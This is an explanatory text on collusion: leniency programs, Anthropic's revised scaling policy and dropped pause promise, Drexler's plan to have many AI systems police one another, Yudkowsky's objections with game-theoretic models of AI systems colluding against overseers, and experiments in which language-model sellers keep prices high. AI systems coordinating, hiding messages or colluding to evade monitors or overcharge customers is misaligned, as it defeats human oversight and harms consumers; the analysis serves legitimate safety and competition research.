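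With leniency, the first to confess gives up the future profit but pays no fine, so confessing is worth zero. Staying silent is worth $2 million if no one else confesses, so a member that trusts the others completely will keep quiet. But if another member confesses first, silence costs $30 million. Confessing is the better choice once a member thinks there is more than a 1 in 16 chance that someone else will confess. In a cartel of five, a chance of under 2 in 100 for each of the other four members is enough.

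Leniency therefore works mainly by making cartel members afraid of one another. The example leaves out customers' damages claims, which leniency doesn't cancel and which make companies slower to come forward. It also leaves out the trust that members build up over years, which seems to have been considerable in the lysine cartel.

Brin's idea of rewarding AI systems that denounce one another resembles leniency, and Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion also depend on making it fragile. But leniency works on companies because they fear fines, their managers fear prison and both can believe a prosecutor's promise. People would have to find something that a misaligned AI system wants or fears as much, and convince it that the offer was real. Convincing it may be difficult because developers often test AI systems with invented situations, so a system offered a deal would have good reason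 to suspect another test.

### What competition did to a promise to pause

AI developers are companies too, and competition puts pressure on their safety promises as it does on their prices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not put them in place in time.

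The promise was always a little less firm than it sounded, because a footnote allowed exceptions, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the capability levels without equivalent protection.

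The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, tied the company's commitments on highly capable models to what its competitors were doing. These were roughly models that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
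| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against a developer with weak safeguards, when competitive pressure is strongest and the public would most want somebody to slow down. In April, Anthropic (2026) made clear in a log of changes to the policy that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit.

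The company's main reason was that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The sellers in the small auction with a polluted neighbor were in the same position. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

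When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. One company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protecting models against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause when it reaches some level of capability has a reason not to admit reaching it.

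Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset that the company was giving up the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", as he put it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund were among the critics at first, because they thought that an actual pause would have been a convincing signal of danger and that other companies might now weaken their own promises. They later decided that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would probably have broken, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. But they argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

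Their reasoning about the policy is persuasive, but its implications for competition are discouraging. The promise was easy to give up because it was voluntary. Anthropic's board could approve the new text after consulting the trust that helps govern the company, and no court could hold the company to the old text. Staff can report violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation, but this only helps expose breaches of the policy and is no use when the company changes the policy itself.

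Competition can also raise standards. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company leading this race also draws others into the race to build superintelligence. Both effects seem real. A competitor gives up far less by publishing a policy than by falling months behind, so the race to the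 top probably works best for measures that require little sacrifice.

According to the same essay, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this a substantial concession, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. So competition had led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but had not prevented it from pausing.

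Outsiders cannot directly check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. That legal risk made the claim somewhat more credible, though competitors could not test it. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors do not punish caution, because a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

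If AI developers agreed to slow down together, each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it. The lysine producers solved the same problem with monthly reports, an auditor and compensation at the end of the year. In the auditor's role, Amodei proposes outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. To make companies comply, he proposes legislation that would limit the pace of development. Such an agreement could protect the public, whereas the lysine cartel cheated it, but competition authorities might still want to look closely at rivals who agree to produce less.

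A law in one country would also not cover developers elsewhere. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries would probably have to reach an agreement.

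## Drexler's proposal to set many different AI systems to expose one another

Leniency programs break up cartels because each member worries that another will confess first. Eric Drexler wants developers to put AI systems in a similar position. He thinks people can get trustworthy results from untrustworthy systems by giving them different jobs, different information, and reasons to expose one another's errors and lies.

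Drexler made the argument in section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence*. He posted a revised version online in 2022, and Yudkowsky and others debated it with him at length. He restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

### Who does what

The 2019 version was about "oracles", Bostrom's word for AI systems that only answer questions. Someone who suspects that an oracle might lie asks several different ones, then has other systems search the answers for errors and tricks. By 2025 Drexler had extended the idea to large projects and divided the work into four jobs.

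- Several AI models compete to propose plans and to criticize them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it.
- Specialized agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
- Other AI systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with regulations, and report to people, who can change the plan.

Suppose a company wants a new chemical plant, and one of the planning models has a hidden aim. It adds a storage tank that the plant doesn't need but that would be useful to the model later. The tank stands out because the rival designs don't include one, and a critic is rewarded for questioning its purpose. The agent that orders the steel has information only about its own part of the job, and the system that checks the invoices has never exchanged a message with the planner. The tank gets built only if all of them let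 it through.

Human organizations already work roughly like this. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler adds that dividing the labor does not mean limiting anyone's ability, so a very capable model could do any of the jobs.

People may have less influence in this arrangement than it seems. A reader of that post pointed out that a plan for a difficult task contains thousands of bytes of information, while picking the best of four billion plans gives the planners only 32 bits, or four bytes, about what the person wants. The reader recommended repeated feedback instead. Ten successive choices between two versions convey as much information as one choice among 1,024 plans, without anyone having to read them all. People can still reject a bad plan, but only if a critic has told them what is wrong with it.

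### When collusion is easy and when it is hard

Drexler accepts that AI systems might collude under some conditions. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it, and he thinks developers have ordinary engineering reasons to choose the ones that hinder it.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the condition that hinders it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems | Several competing answers are better than one |
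| The plot works even if some refuse to join | The plot fails unless all join | Any one of several critics can catch a bad answer |
| Similar systems with shared histories and goals | Different systems, some with opposed goals | Proposers and critics need different goals to do their jobs |
| Any system can send messages to any other | Messages pass only through a few limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
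| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others mostly cannot observe | A fixed model with no memory of earlier tasks gives stable results |
| All know these circumstances and know that the others know | The systems lack shared knowledge of facts that matter for strategy | Each system needs only the information for its own task |

The 2019 version had five conditions on each side, and Drexler added the row about messages in 2022. The lysine cartel, with its five members, regular meetings and monthly sales reports, met almost all the conditions in the left column.

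The row about repeated decisions matters more than it may seem to, as Christiano (2015) explains in *On heterogeneous objectives* with a game about cookies. Each day, each of two agents can steal a cookie, which is worth 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other gains 1. If both steal every day and neither interferes, each earns a point a day, whereas policing each other earns them nothing. Both may therefore keep stealing, even though the chance to gain a point by interfering would seem to deter theft.

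An agent that breaks this truce gets 2 points that day, one for its own cookie and one for interfering, but it gets nothing afterwards if the other agent then polices it every day. So the truce is worth keeping for any agent that values each day's points at more than half of the previous day's.

Letting the agents meet only once removes this reason for a truce, but Christiano found other ways they could reach one. They could make binding promises, read each other's reasoning, pass messages, simulate each other or simply know that they think alike. He was not sure his list was complete. Several of Drexler's conditions are meant to block these routes. In 2022 Drexler also suggested denying the systems a shared clock, so that they could not time a joint move.

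### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued against the proposal much as he had in *AGI Ruin*. He said that if twenty systems are much smarter than the people who set them against one another, and each would be better off if all cooperated, they will find a way to cooperate, perhaps one that no human thought of. He suggested that the method might be simple. A system could consider the range of minds it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

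Drexler replied that this had little to do with his proposal. He had claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, so to refute him, his critics would have to show that every arrangement fails. For that he wanted an argument closer to a theorem than a general remark about smart entities.

Yudkowsky offered no proof, and he agreed that in some possible sets of twenty superintelligences, one would betray the others. But he doubted that people could create such a set with current training methods, which produce systems whose workings nobody understands. He also accepted that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, and asked how they would use those systems to stop someone else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later.

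By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was about which systems people can build and how long they would be useful. Drexler's point about the burden of proof is correct, but it does little to support his case. One reader objected that developers need to know how likely an arrangement is to work, because they have to choose where to put their effort. Drexler agreed that such considerations need weighing.

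Yudkowsky also disliked the choice of task, because systems that police one another must think about deception and other minds, which he considered the most dangerous things for an AI to be good at. He would prefer one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He did not expect that to work either, but thought it would fail less often.

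### Whether the systems' conflict is zero-sum

Another participant in the debate thought the twenty systems would end up fighting one another. Two systems that want to remake the universe in different ways cannot both succeed, so any alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to destroy the other. If that makes their conflict zero-sum, with one's gain always the other's loss, they have no reason to cooperate.

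The reply was that the conflict isn't zero-sum, because both systems can lose. Suppose a system scores 1 if it gets the universe and 0 otherwise. The two scores add up to 1 if either system wins, but to 0 if people switch both off. A system that expects people to switch it off would rather join its rival against them and toss a coin for the universe afterwards, for an expected score of 0.5.

The first participant answered that people win if they switch off both systems, so they are a third player, and either system might just as well ally with them against the other. Yudkowsky had already replied to a similar point. He thinks superintelligent systems could predict one another well enough to rely on a deal, while people could not predict the systems. He added that anyone who could tell that a system would keep its word would not need rival systems to control it, because they could bargain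 with a single system or build one they knew would cooperate.

If one system wanted as many paperclips as possible and another wanted as few as possible, no deal would suit both. Yudkowsky allowed that such opposite goals might give at least one system a reason to betray the other, but he thought building such a pair would take far more control over goals than developers have.

The critics of the zero-sum argument seem to be right that systems can have a common interest now even if they will fight later. But the systems would still have to turn that interest into an agreement. The lysine producers all wanted high prices and still needed ways to stop one another from cheating.

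### A game with twenty systems

Neither side put numbers on the dispute. The following game is an invented illustration, not part of either side's argument.

Twenty AI systems check one another's work, and all notice a chance to seize something together. If all twenty stay silent, each gets a prize V. If any system reports the plot, the plot fails, each reporter gets a smaller reward r, and the silent systems get nothing. The systems decide at the same moment, and each believes that any other will stay silent with probability q, independently of the rest.

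The plot succeeds only if all nineteen others stay silent, which has probability q^19. Silence is therefore worth q^19 × V on average, and reporting is the better choice if the reward r is greater than that. The reward must exceed about 0.38V if q is 0.95, but only about 0.014V if q is 0.8.

The number of systems makes a large difference. The table gives the smallest reward that makes reporting pay, as a share of V.

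| Chance that any other system stays silent | 2 systems | 5 systems | 20 systems | 100 systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.014 | almost 0 |

This supports a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. One commentator found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles, but sided with Yudkowsky about two systems in an unrestricted contest, expecting collusion to become nearly certain as the systems became more capable. AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, is an example of such a contest. In the game, people who rely on a pair of systems have to offer each one almost as much as it could gain by colluding.

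However, having many systems does not guarantee that any will report, because q is only what each system believes about the others. Suppose the reward for reporting is a tenth of the prize V. If every system is sure that the others will stay silent, silence is worth V and reporting is worth V/10, so nobody reports. If every system expects the others to report, silence is worth nothing and reporting earns the reward, so everybody reports. Both outcomes are stable because no system gains by being the only one to act differently.

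The tipping point between them is at a q of about 0.89. Each system does best to stay silent when q is above that and to report when q is below it. The size of the reward has little effect on the tipping point, which is still about 0.70 when the reward is only a thousandth of the prize. The reward therefore matters less than what the systems expect of one another, and Drexler and Yudkowsky are in effect arguing about what determines q.

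The plot's chances depend heavily on how many of the twenty systems it needs. Suppose any fifteen are enough, perhaps because fifteen could act before anyone responded to a report. If q, the chance that each other system joins, is 0.8, a system that joins has an 84 percent chance of seeing the plot succeed, compared with 1.4 percent when all twenty were necessary. In the debate, one reader argued that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large human conspiracies harder too. Drexler is right about plots that need every member, since adding members makes them more likely to fail, and the reader is right about plots that need only a few, since adding members gives them more possible recruits.

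The other change is to penalize silent systems when another system reports. Another reader argued that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them, which for the model would amount to death. At a q of 0.95, a system that values this loss at more than 0.61V does better by reporting, even without a reward. But a system that is certain the others will stay silent expects no penalty, so silence among all the systems can still sustain itself.

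### What determines whether a system trusts the others to stay silent

Yudkowsky's side expects q to be close to 1 for systems that are intelligent enough. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so all superintelligences would arrive at the same ones. Each could then predict the others by looking at its own conclusions, and they could make a deal without communicating.

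If this is right, it also means that the systems' chances of staying silent can't be multiplied together in the game. Nineteen systems that reason alike will probably all stay silent or all report, so the chance that all of them stay silent is q rather than q^19. At a q of 0.8, the reward would have to exceed 0.8V, the same as with only two systems, so the additional systems would not help the people in charge.

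In a footnote to the 2019 argument, Drexler replies that systems clever enough to work out that others like them exist would also work out that the ensemble contains systems unlike them, such as judges whose job is to oppose them. They would then conclude that colluding was risky. This reply depends on the judges actually being different and the systems being unsure how the judges think.

Greater intelligence doesn't obviously favor either side. Even a perfectly rational system in the game faces two self-sustaining outcomes, and it needs some further reason to expect one of them. The most natural reason is that silence is better for all twenty, which is essentially Yudkowsky's point. But a system that is only slightly unsure of each of the others has good reason to report. The plotters are safe only if they can be confident in every member, and Drexler wants to prevent that confidence.

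Christiano doubted that collusion is hard to avoid, because of how AI systems are trained. Standard training gives a system an input, measures how well it did and adjusts it to do slightly better on that input. Suppose a system sees a theft and lets it happen in the hope of a favor later. A version that stopped the theft would have scored higher on that input, so training pushes towards that version. He notes that a theorem supports this under simplifying assumptions, by showing that over a long period the system does about as well as any fixed alternative would have done on the same inputs.

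Drexler limited his argument to systems that developers reward for single actions, where long-term effects count only through human judgments of those actions. The argument applies much less clearly to agents that developers now train on the results of long series of steps, because overlooking something early on can bring more reward later. It may still apply well to a critic that examines one document and gives one verdict, which is a kind of critic Drexler's table recommends.

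Hardly anyone has tested these arguments on systems as capable as the ones they describe. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, would like to fund work toward general results on what makes collusion easier or harder. The factors it names include the agents' similarity, number, communication and goals, which cover much of Drexler's table.

### What the design requires of developers

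The simplest way to build an ensemble is to run the same model many times, but this gives the least protection against collusion. One reader of the 2022 version thought copies would quite likely collude, and added that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. Drexler answered that a design must treat copies as one source of information and should use different models as proposers and critics. Where developers have to use copies, he suggested limiting communication between the copies and rerunning a saved copy many times from the same point, with small changes, to see whether it is hiding something.

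Different models may be fairly similar, though. The most capable ones learned from much of the text that people have ever written, as the same reader pointed out, and researchers have found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Training on so much text also makes it hard to keep strategic knowledge from them. A system that has read about Drexler's proposal has a rough description of the arrangement it might be in, even if its developers tell it nothing.

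Restricting messages is difficult too. Systems that work over the internet have many ways to reach one another, and even permitted messages can carry hidden ones. Some communication is necessary, because a critic has to see the plan and an agent has to receive its instructions. Developers therefore need a way to tell unwanted cooperation from the kind they asked for. In a forum discussion called *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, one participant suggested secrecy as the test. Agents that share a coding task are cooperating if they would tell an outsider what they are doing, and colluding if they would hide their messages. This test would cover the dishonest planner and its tank, but not two systems that let each other's errors pass without sending a message.

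Somebody also has to check the accusations. If a system earns a reward for every report, it gains by reporting plots that do not exist, and if people learn to ignore reports, a true one will be useless. The reward therefore has to depend on proof, which could come from the suspicious plan itself or from further critics. People must understand the proof well enough to act on it, which is easier when it concerns an unnecessary storage tank than when it concerns a flaw that only a superintelligence could see.

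Drexler thinks that developers will meet most of his conditions without being told to, because they make products better. This is plausible for some of them. Companies like to get a second opinion on an important answer, and breaking a big job into parts with budgets is good practice. Limits on memory and independence seem less likely to be met this way. Developers now sell agents that work alone for hours, often with internet access and notes from earlier sessions, because customers want them. *Agenty AGI* (2022), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, is sympathetic to Drexler's view that intelligence doesn't require broad, long-term goals, but also to the belief that developers would want systems with such goals at about the time that Drexler's narrower services reached human level. The market seems to have moved in that direction since then, at least for long tasks.

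An ensemble could also go wrong without any collusion. Another reader of *The Open Agency Model* observed that a system made of well-behaved parts can still drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as a company of decent people can. Drexler's monitors would have to watch the whole project as well as each part.

### Developers who do not adopt it

The proposal protects people only from the systems inside the ensemble. If a developer gives one powerful agent a broad goal and an internet connection, no internal critics can expose it, and other people's critics are monitoring other systems. Drexler acknowledges this in the 2025 version. Even guaranteeing that every AI system would do as its users asked would not be enough, because some users would be careless or malicious. He concludes that the world also needs a "stable defense", meaning protections strong enough to hold against a dangerous system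 that somebody else has built.

Drexler would use ensembles of AI systems to prepare defenses. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that systems with limited roles could still be excellent at engineering, planning and exercises in which one team of AI systems looks for ways to attack and another for ways to defend. The defenders would move first, with far more resources, and could limit what later attackers could access. He did not see this as a dramatic intervention, and compared it to reinforcing a table and bolting it to the floor so that nobody could flip it over.

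The proposal depends on having enough time. One participant accepted that such systems would be good enough for the job but doubted that careful developers could build them before less careful ones built a more general system. The participant guessed that doing so would take at least a hundred times the resources going into general systems. Anthropic gave a similar concern as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

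*The Open Agency Model* acknowledges that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve". Drexler's design would leave people with less to agree on, since they would not have to solve alignment first. But governments, rather than rival AI systems, would still have to persuade or force developers who preferred a single powerful agent to cooperate.

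## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about AI systems that check one another's work. Researchers have run many experiments on a simpler case, in which programs compete to sell similar products. Economists can calculate the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Comparing it with what the programs charge makes it fairly easy to see whether these rivals restrain one another.

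Programs that charge more than this may be colluding tacitly, meaning without any message or agreement. A high price alone does not prove collusion, because sellers can also overcharge out of habit or by mistake.

### When a cartel holds

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns 10 a week when both charge the competitive price and 15 when both charge a higher cartel price. If one undercuts the cartel price, it earns 25 that week. The other station then returns to the competitive price permanently, so the station that undercut it earns 10 in every later week.

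Whether a station gains by cheating depends on how much it values profit in later weeks. Economists measure this with the discount factor, d, the value today of one unit of profit a week from now. If d is 0.9, a profit of 10 next week is worth 9 today, and a profit of 10 the week after is worth 8.1.

Keeping to the cartel price is worth 15 + 15d + 15d² and so on, which adds up to 15/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 25 now and 10 a week afterwards, or 25 + 10d/(1 − d). After multiplying both by (1 − d), the cartel price is at least as good if

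15 ≥ 25(1 − d) + 10d

which means that d must be at least 10/15, or about 0.67. At a d of 0.9, the cartel is worth 150 and cheating 115. At 0.5, the cartel is worth 30 and cheating 35, so the cartel collapses.

The same steps work for any profits and give the general condition:

d ≥ (cheating profit − cartel profit) / (cheating profit − competitive profit)

The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains in the first week. The bottom is that gain plus what the cheater loses in each week of punishment. Both stations have to meet the condition, so one impatient owner is enough to break the cartel.

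Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that sustaining a higher cartel price takes more patience, because undercutting it is more tempting. They also consider a rival that notices cheating only some of the time. With the profits above, the minimum d is 0.67 if the rival always notices, 0.80 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in five. This is why the lysine producers reported their sales every month.

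The condition only determines whether a cartel could last once it exists. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that patient sellers could in theory settle near either the competitive price or the monopoly price. Finding out which one a given program will reach requires running it.

### Learning programs, petrol stations and rents

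The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge next, given each pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round. Each entry is an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price. After each round, the program adjusts the entry it just used towards the profit it earned plus its best estimate of future profit. It often tries random prices at first, then does so less and less.

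Two such programs end up charging more than the competitive price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) describes Calvano and colleagues' finding that when one seller cut its price, the other punished the cut, and the two then returned to the high price. The programs learned to do this from their own profits, without anyone programming them to.

Other economists doubt that this is always collusion. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting is profitable, so its high price reflects a failure to learn. Prices also depend heavily on which programs compete. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs with one another and with copies of themselves, in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairs had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was a program that favors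 prices that might still turn out to be highly profitable. When it competed against a copy of itself, prices stayed close to the maximum allowed.

Field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024). According to Lee, in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose where both adopted pricing software but not where only one did. Evidently a rival was some check on a station using the software only if the rival had not adopted it too. The margins alone don't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

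Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not apply to programs that arrive at high prices by themselves. The US Justice Department took another approach in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case ended in a settlement. Keppo and colleagues report that it targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms, on the theory that shared data helps competitors coordinate. This fits the cartel condition, because landlords who can see one another's rents will quickly notice if one undercuts the rest.

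### Language models as sellers

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can set prices without special training if someone describes the market to it in words and asks for a price. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI for some domestic ticket prices, and a senior Justice Department official has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

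Most experiments on language models as sellers copy one by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024. In Lee's description, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. They were told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. The sellers could not write to each other. Each saw a record of recent rounds and kept short notes for itself on its plans and what it had learned.

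Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds, whereas the simpler programs that Bichler and colleagues tested often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level. Concern about price wars often appeared in the sellers' notes.

Keppo and colleagues asked whether this would still happen if the sellers differed from one another, as real companies do. They used an open 32-billion-parameter model, a smaller version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost the seller $1, and with two sellers the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. The researchers didn't give the model the demand formula, so it had to learn from its sales. They set its patience by writing a discount factor into the instructions, 0.95 for a patient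 seller and 0 for one meant to consider only the current round. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. There were ten runs of each kind.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported as above the competitive price by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient sellers | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient sellers | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
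| Only one can see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Language model against Q-learning that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Language model against Q-learning that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Models with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | $1.51 | 3% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both reduced prices, as the theory predicts. A difference in size between two models hardly mattered, because the larger model kept a fairly steady price and the smaller one gradually followed it. Language models never reached stable prices with a Q-learning program, whose prices jumped around in a way they could not influence. In the two rows with Q-learning and the row with five sellers, the average uses only the lowest price in the final round of each run, so typical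 prices were somewhat higher than these averages.

The figures for three, four and five sellers are too low for another reason. Keppo and colleagues compared all prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Lee, who used the same demand formula, gives $1.33 for four sellers. The formula also gives the competitive prices for three and five sellers, the price a full cartel would choose, and the lowest discount factor at which that cartel could hold.

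| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Full cartel price | Price reached | Above the competitive price by | Discount factor a full cartel needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% | 0.62 |

Three sellers therefore reached the full cartel price, and four did about as well as two relative to the competitive price. Adding sellers eventually made collusion harder, but five still overcharged by at least 15 percent. Their patience of 0.95 was far above the 0.62 that a cartel of five needs to last, so the difficulty of settling on a common price seems to have stopped them from forming one.

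The row with one impatient seller is also odd. That seller has a discount factor of zero, so the cartel condition rules out any cartel, yet prices were still 10 percent above the competitive level. One explanation doesn't require either seller to threaten the other. If a patient seller charges more, an impatient rival can also profitably charge a little more, and the patient seller gains from this. Under the demand formula, the best price for a patient seller that expects this response is about $1.65, which is where the patient seller settled in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail.

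Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, which is 57 percent above the competitive price. The markup was still 36 percent when the sellers were unequally patient and 42 percent when they had unequal data, so differences between sellers did much less to prevent high prices than with the DeepSeek model. But the $2.31 price looks more like poor judgment than clever collusion, because a cartel would choose $1.92. At $2.31, sellers lose so many customers that each earns only about 7 percent more than at the competitive price, compared with about 51 percent more at $1.92.

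### Markets that mix different models

One possible remedy for a model that tends to keep prices high is for competing sellers to use models from different developers. Lee tested this in September 2026 with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. He used each company's cheapest version, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, and Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times.

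He measured the outcome by profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a full cartel. The results for eight of the eleven combinations follow.

| Four sellers | Profit on Lee's scale | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
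| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Overall, the mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than those with a single model. Profit depended far more on which models were selling than on whether they were mixed. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both stopped adjusting their prices after about 30 rounds. Prices fell from their opening levels and then stayed fixed, so markets with Gemini usually ended up with high prices. Two Gemini sellers raised the profit figure for a market otherwise made up of DeepSeek sellers from 0.24 to 0.73.

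Gemini gained little from this. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, its average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79, and that small difference moved about a quarter of the possible cartel gain from Gemini to DeepSeek. A regulator looking for the company that profited most would therefore have found one that followed a high price rather than set it.

Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average market with one model, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. The drop in collusion passes only one of Lee's two statistical tests after he corrects for having tested seven mixtures, and no other single mixture passes either test. The GPT sellers failed differently. Their prices drifted above the cartel level in most runs without ever settling, which was bad for both them and their customers.

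In a 2026 study summarized by Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly found that mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion in a different market. Two sellers chose how much of each of two goods to produce, and could collude by dividing the market between them. The researchers compared pairs of the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) with pairs of different models.

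This contradicts Keppo and colleagues less than it may seem to. In their mixture of algorithms, a language model competed with a Q-learning program, which learns in a completely different way. Language models from different companies have more in common, since they learn from much of the same text. Two companies that want different pricing programs would probably have to choose different methods, not just different suppliers.

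How a company connects a model to its market also matters. Bichler and colleagues showed some sellers all past prices, including the rival's, and asked them for a new price every round. These sellers kept prices high when they played against copies of themselves, even though all customers bought from the cheapest seller. Other sellers saw only a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to prices, which the program then used for the next 25 rounds. Their prices moved towards the competitive level.

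When one seller saw the full list and the other saw only a summary of its own results, both could keep their prices above cost. The seller with the full list set a high price, and its rival learned to charge a bit less. Occasionally the first seller cut its price briefly to win back customers, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine how a company uses a model, as well as the model and its instructions.

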